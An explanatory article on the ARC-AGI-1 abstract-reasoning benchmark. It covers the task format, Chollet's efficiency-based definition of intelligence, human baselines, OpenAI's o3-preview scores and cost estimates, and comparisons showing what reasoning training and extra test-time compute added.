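# How ARC-AGI-1 was solved: reasoning models, test-time adaptation and what their scores show

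## The ARC-AGI-1 test and the limit it was meant to expose

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of 1,000 small puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released it in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. People with no special training solve most of the puzzles. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solved almost none of them in roughly the first four years.

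Scores then rose quickly. During 2024, small models that trained on each puzzle as they attempted it passed 50% on hidden puzzles, and that December a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 75.7%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that the best commercial system solved more than 96% by early 2026. Researchers still disagree about which change in the systems caused the rise and whether the systems now do what Chollet had in mind. Understanding either question requires some detail about the test.

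### What a solver sees

Researchers call each puzzle a task. A task contains demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that the rule produces from it, and test inputs for which the solver must produce the outputs. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test and its competitions, specifies two to ten demonstration pairs per task (typically three) and one to three test inputs (typically one). Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which the files store as digits. A person sees the grid as a picture, but a language model usually receives the digits as text, row by row.

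Task 0ca9ddb6 is one of the easy ones. Its first demonstration pair, which GEOMETOR's *005 • History* reproduces in a log of a model working on ARC puzzles, has one red cell and one blue cell on an otherwise empty 9-by-9 grid. In the output, four yellow cells touch the red cell at its corners and four orange cells touch the blue cell at its sides. After this pair a solver could still suppose that every coloured cell gains markings of some kind. The second pair, from GEOMETOR's *004 • History*, rules that out. Here R stands for red, B for blue, L for light blue, Y for yellow, O for orange and a dot for an empty cell:

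```
Input                  Output

. . . L . . . . .      . . . L . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .      . . . . . Y . Y .
. . . . . . R . .      . . O . . . R . .
. . B . . . . . .      . O B O . Y . Y .
. . . . . . . . .      . . O . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .      . . . . . . O . .
. . . . . . B . .      Y . Y . . O B O .
. R . . . . . . .      . R . . . . O . .
. . . . . . . . .      Y . Y . . . . . .
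```

The light-blue cell in the top row gains nothing. So the rule is that red cells gain yellow cells at their four corners, blue cells gain orange cells on their four sides, and other colours stay as they are. Nothing in the world connects red with yellow corners, so a solver can only learn the connection from the example pairs. A small child has the concepts that the rule uses (a cell, its sides, its corners).

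An answer is correct only if the output grid is the right size and every cell is the right colour, so an answer to 0ca9ddb6 with one orange cell missing gets no credit. Current rules allow two attempts at each test input, down from the three Chollet originally allowed. A system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

The 1,000 tasks fall into four subsets:

| Subset | Tasks | Access | Use |
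|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400, easier | Published | Teaching the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation set | 400, harder | Published, so open to leakage into training data | Self-testing |
| Semi-private set | 100, harder | Unpublished, but the providers of commercial models receive the tasks on their servers | Verifying commercial models |
| Private set | 100, harder | Unpublished, used only offline | The competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests |

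### What Chollet wanted a score to measure

In 2019, AI researchers usually demonstrated progress with programs that beat champions at chess or Go, or labelled photographs more accurately than earlier programs. Chollet objected that much of the intelligence behind such skill can belong to the developers. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, or give it so much practice that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation. A chess engine built this way plays superbly but cannot learn draughts.

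He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the tasks lay from that practice. In simplified form the measure is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system performs a task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of a good solution that the practice material does not supply. Chollet defines these quantities precisely using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. His full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over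 the courses of practice a system might have had.

Two systems that each solve half of the private set have equal skill, but they can differ in intelligence on Chollet's measure. If one trained on the 400 public training tasks and the other on half a million puzzles that its developers generated to resemble the hidden tasks, the second is less intelligent. It had more experience, and its generalization difficulty is lower because its training puzzles will have covered many of the hidden rules already. A program that someone wrote by hand to solve task 0ca9ddb6 scores zero on this measure because it has nothing left to generalize.

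ARC was an attempt to control for prior knowledge and practice so that the score would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, abilities that human infants seem to have or acquire very early: seeing objects as coherent and lasting, recognising goals, counting small numbers, and basic geometry. They require no language or factual knowledge. Practice is limited to the public tasks and the few example pairs in the task being solved. The hidden tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise program in the answers.

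Language models fit this design badly. Their training text covers a large part of the internet. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out that this includes GitHub, which holds the solutions to the public evaluation set and example programs from past contests. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can say how large its experience term is. A verified score measures only the skill term in the formula, and the other terms require other evidence.

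The formula also has no term for computation. ARC Prize acknowledges that a program with unlimited computing power could solve ARC-AGI by brute force, trying every combination of a fixed set of grid operations until one fits the demonstrations. Its Kaggle contest limits computation for that reason.

Fluid abstraction means forming the general rule behind a new task from a few examples rather than retrieving a practised one. A high score shows this only if the tasks are new to the system and its practice on similar puzzles is small, or at least known. The correct grids must also come from the rule, which exact-match scoring cannot check. Most AI studies report accuracy and assume that it reflects competence, a habit that *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that solves an ARC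 task has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications. Someone who has understood task 0ca9ddb6 can mark up any new grid of red and blue cells, explain the rule to a friend, and spot a wrong answer, but one correct grid from a model does not show that it can do these things.

Some critics question the definition of intelligence behind ARC. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. Chollet anticipated some of this criticism, writing that nobody had yet tested whether ARC scores predict anything beyond ARC, and that solvers might find shortcuts. Solvers did find them early on.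 In the 2020 contest, the brute-force programs, taken together, solved 49% of the private tasks with methods that hardly anyone would describe as abstraction.

### Several human levels

"Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can mean almost anything between 48% and 100%, depending on who sat the test and how the researchers counted.

The high human scores come from very small groups. Chollet reported in 2019 that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Two people later worked through the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. These results establish that people can solve the puzzles, which is what the designers wanted to know, but they are weak evidence of how well an ordinary person would do.

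*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured human performance on all 800 public tasks by testing 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker received five random tasks (ten, for some early participants) from either the training set or the evaluation set, with no time limit. About ten people attempted each evaluation task. Workers had three attempts per task and learned after each one whether it was correct. On the public evaluation set, average accuracy was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. On the easier training set, it was 59.9%, 72.6% and 76.2%. An earlier, often quoted estimate of 83.8% was based on only 40 training tasks.

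Since models get two attempts, 60% is the natural human average to compare with their scores on the public evaluation set. That average is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people who took evaluation tasks left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculate that it would be 52.4% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 65.4% if they had solved them all. Scores also varied widely: a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and one in six solved none. Everyone received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus for solving one randomly chosen task, and LeGris and colleagues describe the result as the typical performance of an internet worker at that rate of pay.

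They suggest that a better guide to human competence is the share of tasks that at least one participant solved, which was 790 of 800, or 98.8%. This is fair evidence that people can solve these puzzles, but it pools about ten people with three attempts each, so it shouldn't be compared with the score of a single model that gets two attempts.

Even the 60% is not strictly comparable with a model's score. The workers knew that their first answer had failed before they gave a second, which gave them an advantage over a model that submits two answers together. But they had to paint their answers with a mouse, on output grids that averaged 235 cells, and some of their errors were presumably slips of the hand. The study also covers only public tasks, while the model scores that count come from hidden ones.

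Vahdati and colleagues cite this study for the claim that an average worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks, but the study's figure is 64.2%, even with three attempts. Its only numbers close to 77% are for the training set. ARC Prize required a score of 85% for its $600,000 grand prize, which matches none of these averages. A model that scores 75% would score well above the average paid worker but below both people who tried the private set, so it could reasonably be described as either above or below human level.

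### Scores up to the middle of 2024

For years, no machine came near any of these levels. The winner of the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. By 2023 the best score was 33%. Language models did far worse. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 0%, and GPT-4o, its flagship of 2024, scored 5%. Over those four years, language models improved enormously on almost every other test people gave them.

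In mid-2024 ARC Prize measured three leading models with minimal prompting and reran the winning program of 2020, whose author goes by the name icecuber:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020) | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

All four did better on the public tasks, although ARC Prize had intended the harder subsets to be equally difficult. It offered several possible reasons: chance in small samples, models that had seen the public solutions, solvers fitted too closely to the public tasks, or an easier public set. GPT-4o's gap of four points could well be chance, but Icecuber's gap of 22 points is too large for that, since a score of 17% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about four points. Icecuber also can't have learned the solutions from GitHub, because it is a search program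 from 2020. Either the public set is easier or Icecuber's developer tuned its operations to the tasks he could see, and in both cases public scores tend to overstate how well a solver does on unseen tasks.

The flat scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o supported the strong claim that a language model cannot adapt to a task whose rule was not among the patterns it learned in training. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which are then frozen. On this view, a frozen model can only apply and recombine the patterns it has learned, and making it larger only gives it more patterns. ARC tasks would expose this limit because they are designed to have new rules.

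The argument was weaker than the scores made it seem. A model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so a prompt containing demonstration pairs could in principle steer a frozen model to a new rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weights were also frozen, yet it scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o. The same leaderboard listed a 43% on the semi-private set for Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had GPT-4o generate and refine many Python programs for each task and submitted the output of the most promising ones, using the same weights with which GPT-4o had scored 5%. The mid-2024 evidence supported only the narrower claim that frozen models fail when they answer directly.

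Greenblatt's system used far more test-time compute than the plain model did. Test-time compute is computation done on a task after training, such as longer reasoning or more attempts. A reasoning model uses it differently. It is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Test-time adaptation is the broadest of these terms. It covers any method that fits a system to a particular task during the test, whether by changing its weights, searching for a program or reasoning at length.

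Solvers also differ in what they produce. In transduction, the system predicts the output grid without first stating a rule. Given 0ca9ddb6, it would write out the 81 colours of the answer one after another. In induction, the system writes a program and runs it on the test input. For this task, the program would paint yellow at the corners of every red cell and orange at the sides of every blue one. An inductive solver can check its program against the demonstration pairs before answering, and a person can read the program afterwards. A transductive solver outputs only the grid, and any rule it followed stays inside the network.

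## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024: scores, samples and cost

When ARC Prize closed its 2024 contest, the best verified score on the semi-private set was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 18%. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a successor, o3, in a broadcast where ARC Prize presented the model's results alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

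ARC Prize now calls the model it tested "o3-preview" because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model. OpenAI trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public training tasks.

### The test and its results

ARC Prize ran the test at OpenAI's invitation and published the details the same day in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The test used the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose the two settings, 6 and 1,024 samples per task. A sample seems to be one complete attempt, in which the model reads the task, writes a chain of thought and arrives at an answer. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

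| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in the whole run | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not reported |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not reported |

ARC Prize calls the 6-sample setting "high-efficiency" in its table and "low-compute" elsewhere, and likewise calls the 1,024-sample setting "low-efficiency" or "high-compute". On the semi-private set, the 1,024-sample setting used about 170 times as many tokens but took only eleven times as long, so OpenAI must have run most of the samples in parallel.

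Both public scores are far above the 60% that LeGris and colleagues measured for paid internet workers with two attempts at the same tasks. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and said o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. It also said o3 was not artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

### Why the result did not win the Grand Prize

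The Grand Prize required 85% on the private set, which o3-preview never attempted, so its 87.5% on a different set did not qualify. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), an entry had to work through the 100 private tasks within 12 hours on a Kaggle machine with a single P100 (an older graphics chip) and no internet connection, and its developers had to publish their code.

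OpenAI's model could not meet these conditions. It ran only on OpenAI's servers, so testing it meant sending the tasks to OpenAI over the internet, which the offline rule exists to prevent. OpenAI also did not publish the model. The contest had ended on 10 November, almost six weeks before the announcement. ARC Prize said it would keep the Grand Prize open until somebody produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%.

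The model's compute use would also have ruled it out of the Kaggle competition. Chollet and colleagues put the compute available to a Kaggle entry at about $10. Their separate public leaderboard for commercial models used the semi-private set and allowed up to $10,000. ARC Prize ranked the 6-sample result first on that leaderboard and reported the 1,024-sample result as over the limit.

### More attempts of the same length

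The token counts show where the extra compute went. Six samples on each of 100 tasks make 600 samples, and 1,024 samples on each make 102,400:

> 33.5 million tokens ÷ 600 samples ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample
>
> 5.7 billion tokens ÷ 102,400 samples ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

The expensive run scored 12 points higher because the model made more attempts at each puzzle. The average attempt was the same length in both runs.

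The public-set figures do not fit this pattern. With 6 samples per task, the model used 111 million tokens, or about 46,000 per sample. That is fairly close to the semi-private rate, and easier tasks could explain the difference. With 1,024 samples per task, it used 9.5 billion tokens, or only 23,000 per sample. At the semi-private rate, that run would have used almost 23 billion. The model may have stopped early on some tasks, or ARC Prize may have counted samples or tokens differently, but ARC Prize has not explained the gap. Only the semi-private figures therefore support the claim that attempts stayed equally long.

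OpenAI has not disclosed how o3 chose what to submit from its 1,024 answers. Most outside observers assume a majority vote, which selects the most common answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, takes this view in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), as does Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). Lambert infers it from earlier OpenAI results for o1, the model before o3, that used a majority vote over 64 samples. A competitor's notes on the contest, *State of the art*, raise another possibility, that the model read all its answers and picked one. ARC Prize guessed that o3 used a guided search through possible chains of thought.

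The constant length of the samples is consistent with independent attempts followed by a vote, but does not prove it. Lambert first used the estimated cost, which implied about 80 million tokens per answer. Some people had supposed that o3 used an elaborate search, because no model could write that many tokens in one stream. Dividing by the 1,024 samples gave a chain of thought of about 78,000 tokens, which is long but possible, and the published token counts lowered the figure to about 55,000.

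### When voting helps

Suppose a model produces the correct grid in 20% of its samples on some task, and no single wrong grid makes up more than 5%. In 1,024 samples, the correct grid gets about 205 votes and the most common wrong grid gets at most about 51, so the correct grid wins easily. With only six samples, the outcome is mostly luck, because the correct grid has a 26% chance of not appearing at all and only a 34% chance of appearing twice or more.

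Suppose instead that the correct grid still comes up in 20% of samples, but one particular wrong grid comes up in 30%. In 1,024 samples, the wrong grid gets about 307 votes and the correct one about 205. The vote then fails almost every time, whereas with six samples the correct grid would sometimes win by chance. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps only when that answer is correct.

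ARC's rules loosen this condition slightly by allowing two attempts at each test input. A solver that submits its two most common grids would still pass the second task. It would fail only if two different wrong grids were each more common than the correct one. Whether OpenAI chose its second attempt this way is also unknown.

If OpenAI did use a vote, the model was already producing the correct grid more often than any other on the dozen or so extra tasks it solved with 1,024 samples, but by too small a margin for six samples to show it. A contributor to *o3*, an online discussion thread from the week of the announcement, infers that any single attempt at those tasks was probably wrong. Someone who has grasped a rule usually applies it correctly more often than not. But some of the failures may have been slips in copying out a large grid, which would also produce many different wrong answers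 and leave the correct one as the most common. The scores alone do not show whether the model rarely found the rule or found it and then made mistakes in applying it.

The 6-sample score is harder to attribute to repetition. Another contributor to the same thread argues that six attempts are too few to lift a much weaker model to 75.7%, even with a very good way of recognising a correct answer. This is slightly overstated, because a model that solved every task with a probability of one in five would reach 74% with six tries and a perfect checker. But real models solve some tasks almost always and others almost never, and repetition adds little in either case. There is also no sign that o3-preview had a perfect checker, and a vote over six samples would help much less. Most of the 75.7% therefore probably reflects what the model could do in a single attempt. ARC Prize did not publish a single-sample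 score, which would have settled the question.

### How certain the scores are

A score of 75.7% on 100 tasks looks more precise than it is. The decimal appears, as Mitchell explains, because some tasks have more than one test input. The larger uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. If the 100 semi-private tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* the number of tasks:

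> standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

The standard error is 4.3 points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score. A range of two standard errors around each score, which would normally contain the true rate, runs from about 67% to 84% for the 6-sample setting and from about 81% to 94% for the larger one. The 87.5% score is less than one standard error above the Grand Prize threshold of 85%, so the same model could easily have scored below the threshold on a fresh set of 100 tasks. Mitchell considers 100 tasks too few for strong conclusions and asks for a larger hidden test.

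More samples almost certainly helped o3 improve from 75.7% to 87.5%, even though these ranges overlap. Both runs used the same 100 tasks, so a lucky draw of easy tasks would have raised both scores. The score also rose by nearly 9 points on the public set, which has four times as many tasks.

ARC Prize tested on both sets partly to look for overfitting, meaning that a system does well on published tasks because its training or design fits those tasks in particular. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points between the two sets as a warning. For o3-preview the gaps were 7.1 points with 6 samples and 4.0 with 1,024, each within about one and a half standard errors of zero. This is mildly reassuring, but comparing the sets would not reveal a problem that affected both equally. OpenAI's earlier models had also already been run on the semi-private tasks, so those tasks had passed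 through the company's servers. Some contributors to *o3* suspected OpenAI of training on them, but their only evidence was the company's motive.

None of this undermines the main finding. Even the low end of the range for the 6-sample setting, 67%, is well above the previous leaderboard high of 53.6% and nearly four times o1-preview's score.

### Three estimates of the cost

OpenAI never published what the test cost to run. ARC Prize estimated it by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per token. Because o3-preview never went on sale, ARC Prize had to use another model's price, which it has done three times.

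In December 2024, ARC Prize calculated o3's cost at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for o1. At that rate, the 6-sample run on the semi-private set cost $2,012, or about $20 a task. ARC Prize gave no cost for the 1,024-sample runs. According to Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, it said only that pricing was still undecided and that these runs used roughly 172 times as much compute. Readers multiplied $20 by 172 and got more than $3,000 a task.

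In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to basing its cost estimates for o3 on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and every estimate rose tenfold. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told TechCrunch, in a report republished by BusinessGhana, that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute it used, but was "still a proxy". Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the high-compute estimate went from about $3,400 to $30,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize removed the high-compute result from its leaderboard chart.

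In December 2025 it changed the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, which reversed most of the increase. The table below compares the estimates for the semi-private set. The March price and the 1,024-sample costs in the first two rows are calculated from the token counts and the tenfold change.

| Date of estimate | Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
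|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's current table lists a cost of $66,772, or $167 a task, for the 6-sample run on the public set, but this figure seems to be out of date. The run used 111 million tokens, which at $80 per million cost $8,880, or about $22 a task. The original estimate, which Willison recorded on the day of the announcement, was $6,677. The listed figure is ten times that amount, so it is almost certainly left over from March. It makes the public tasks appear to cost six times as much as the semi-private ones, although the model used fewer tokens on each.

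Whether the 6-sample result qualified for the public leaderboard also depends on which price is used. Under the rule Lambert quotes, the $10,000 limit covered all 500 tasks, public and semi-private together. The two 6-sample runs cost $8,689 at the original price, which is within the limit, but $11,560 at the current price. ARC Prize still describes the 75.7% score as within budget, which is true if only the semi-private run counts.

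Dollar figures are a poor measure of computation because a company can change its prices. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens "for the very same model", as Willison (2025) noted. Token counts don't depend on pricing. In the December 2024 test, the model wrote an average of about 335,000 tokens per semi-private task in one setting and 57 million in the other. In a thread, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, converts the larger number into about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for every puzzle (Ord, 2025).

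### Whether the cost counts against the result

ARC Prize has paid people to solve these tasks and estimates the cost at about $5 per task. By the current estimate, o3-preview cost about five times as much with 6 samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024. Because Chollet defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, the more expensive score might seem to be weaker evidence of intelligence under his definition.

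Chollet's formula for intelligence, as he wrote it, has no term for computation. A system that learned a new rule from three demonstrations would therefore count as highly efficient however much computation it used.

But Chollet and ARC Prize have never treated computation as irrelevant. Mitchell points out that Chollet also suggested that intelligent systems should perhaps use little computation when they solve a new task, and she agrees. After the o3 test, ARC Prize required every reported result to include cost. It now states in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This adds a requirement to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. The addition may be sensible, but someone who rejects it can accept the rest of the definition and still count the 87.5% in full.

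A better reason to care about cost is that it may reveal how a system finds its answers, since brute force can solve ARC tasks too. Mitchell at first said that solving the tasks "by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". She then withdrew the term "brute-force" because the trained model determines which chains of thought o3 produces, so o3 does not try possibilities blindly. She prefers to call this heuristic search, meaning a search guided by what the model has learned about which possibilities are promising.

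ARC Prize also denied that o3's scores came from brute force, and argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same results. This is hard to accept without qualification, because in ARC Prize's own technical report Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method, which had GPT-4o write and repair Python programs, could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. They conclude that a score now describes an approach at a given compute budget, not the approach alone. The estimate is extrapolated from a few thousand programs per task, and nobody has tested it. If it is roughly right, an older model with a suitable program around it could have scored close to o3-preview's 87.5%, but for several million dollars instead of the $456,000 that o3-preview's run cost at current prices.

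Ord made the most detailed case against being impressed by the result in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). OpenAI and ARC Prize drew their charts with compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the compute used. A straight line on such a chart means that each further point takes more compute than the last by a constant factor, even though the line looks like steady progress. Ord calls exponentially rising costs the signature of brute force, but grants that refined methods sometimes show them too. In the semi-private results, going from 6 samples to 1,024 took between seven and eight doublings of compute, and each doubling added about 1.6 points. At the current price, each additional task solved cost about $38,000.

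This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because returns have to shrink as a score approaches 100%. The gain of 1.6 points per doubling also means that the larger run corrected about half of the failures that remained after six samples, which sounds much better. Two settings are also too few to show the shape of a curve. Still, the 57 million tokens used per task give Ord's view some support. In his April 2025 thread, he wrote that his ten-year-old child can solve these puzzles in about four minutes, and that a thousand long attempts are "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

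That objection applies mainly to the 87.5% score. With six samples, a number of attempts that a person might make, the model scored 75.7% at a price of the same order as human labour, although it wrote far more than any person would. In April 2025 Ord argued that this result had also become less impressive, because the revised price put it barely above the trend of the o1 models. He used the o1-pro price, which ARC Prize later replaced with a price 7.5 times lower.

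Cost is also the part of the result that became outdated fastest. In January 2025 Ord put the high-compute setting at about $3,000 a task, against $3 for a person. The cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling about fourfold each year, so he expected the thousandfold gap to close in around five years, and in less than six. The price fell much faster. A year after the o3 test, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model, described the gain in efficiency on ARC-AGI-1 as stark.

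## Comparisons between models: what reasoning training added

o3-preview's 75.7% was fifteen times GPT-4o's 5%, and the usual explanation is that OpenAI had trained the newer model to reason before answering. That was only one of the differences. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, ran it six times on each puzzle and let it write far more text. Two models isolate the effect of one ingredient only if they are alike in everything else, and companies have little reason to release such pairs. But ARC Prize tested several other models on the semi-private tasks around the same time, and some of them allow better comparisons.

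The table combines scores from two ARC Prize publications: *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which used the same prompt for every model, and *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). DeepSeek is a Chinese company that released the weights of its reasoning models. The cost of o3-preview is ARC Prize's current estimate.

| Model | Reasoning training | Semi-private score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
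|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 5% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 14% | not reported | not reported |
| o1-mini | Yes | 9.5% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Yes | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 18% | not reported | not reported |
| o1, low effort | Yes | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | Yes | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
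| o1, high effort | Yes | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Yes, and on ARC tasks | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o1-preview, and both received the same prompt. The reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 13 points higher, which is too large a difference to explain by chance. Reasoning training may not account for all of it, because OpenAI has not disclosed how else the two models differ.

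Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, scored 14%, four points below o1-preview, and a gap that small on 100 tasks could easily be luck. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, both models scored 21%, with Claude taking 0.3 minutes per task and o1-preview taking 4.2. The smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, scored below Claude on both sets. In the autumn of 2024, then, the choice of underlying model affected ARC scores as much as reasoning training did.

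o1's result was modest despite its excellent scores in mathematics and programming contests. ARC Prize argued that this was because OpenAI had moved from a model that memorizes answers to one that memorizes reasoning. Such a model would do well when a problem calls for steps like those it has practised, and badly when it needs a new line of reasoning. Three months later, o3-preview's result made this explanation harder to believe, although its defenders could reply that the model had practised the necessary steps when OpenAI trained it on ARC tasks.

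DeepSeek's results fit the same pattern. The company built R1-Zero and R1 on its ordinary model, V3. Reasoning training raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from about 40% to 71% for R1-Zero and 76% for R1. On ARC-AGI-1, both models scored roughly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had. A V3 score on the same ARC tasks would isolate what the training added, but ARC Prize's analysis compares results before and after training only for mathematics.

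Comparing R1-Zero with R1 isolates the effect of supervised fine-tuning fairly well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, whereas R1 also had this step, in which a model learns from labelled examples of good reasoning. Their scores differ by 1.8 points, which is well within chance, so the examples seem to have added little on these puzzles. They may have made the model more concise, since R1 wrote about half as much. ARC Prize considers R1-Zero more important because its training did not depend on people to label reasoning.

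### Longer reasoning and more attempts

The cleanest comparison is between o1's low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, which change how long the model reasons but not its weights. The score rose from 20.5% to 35% as the average length of its reasoning rose from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens. (A list by Mike Knoop that Interconnects reproduced in December 2024 has 32% for high effort, a difference of about three tasks.) Tripling the length of o1's reasoning raised its score as much as replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview had.

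These three settings give a rough idea of how far length alone could take the model. From low to medium effort, o1 gained almost 12 points per doubling of tokens, and from medium to high about 5. Over the whole range the average was about 9. o3-preview wrote 335,000 tokens per task in its cheaper setting, nearly four doublings more than o1 at high effort:

> at 5.3 points per doubling: 35 + 3.9 × 5.3 ≈ 56%
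>
> at 8.8 points per doubling: 35 + 3.9 × 8.8 ≈ 69%

Both numbers are guesses, and the higher one is probably an overestimate because the gains were already shrinking. o3-preview's tokens also came from six separate attempts, not one very long one. Still, the calculation suggests that extra text could explain a good part of the gap between o1 and o3-preview, but probably not all of it.

The only data point for o1 with repeated attempts is o1 pro, a more expensive version, which Knoop lists at about 50%. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert cites in Interconnects, o1 pro takes a majority vote over several parallel answers. Lambert thinks o3-preview's 6-sample setting was something close to this. If he is right, both systems benefited similarly from repeated attempts, and the 26-point difference between their scores came from a better model or from training on ARC tasks.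 The 50% figure deserves little weight, though, because Knoop gives it only approximately and his list seems to mix task sets. Its 21% for o1-preview matches the public score, not the semi-private one.

A model can also reach a score of this size without reasoning training. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how Jeremy Berman raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6%. His system had the model write up to 500 Python functions per task, tested them on the demonstration pairs and used the best as the starting point for new ones. The model's weights did not change, so the gain of nearly 40 points came from the surrounding program and the extra computation it used.

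### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model named o3, which it said it had not trained directly on ARC tasks. The release looked like a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes the condition they want to study, in this case whether o3 had ARC training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

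Had o3 solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still about 16 points below o3-preview's cheaper setting. It is tempting to credit the difference to ARC training, but ARC Prize lists five ways in which the released o3 differs from o3-preview:

1. It is a different model.
2. It accepts images as well as text, while o3-preview accepted only text.
3. It has less test-time compute available to it.
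4. OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC tasks, although ARC Prize expects that it met some of them indirectly, since they are public.
5. OpenAI tuned it for conversation and for use in products, which brings different strengths and weaknesses.

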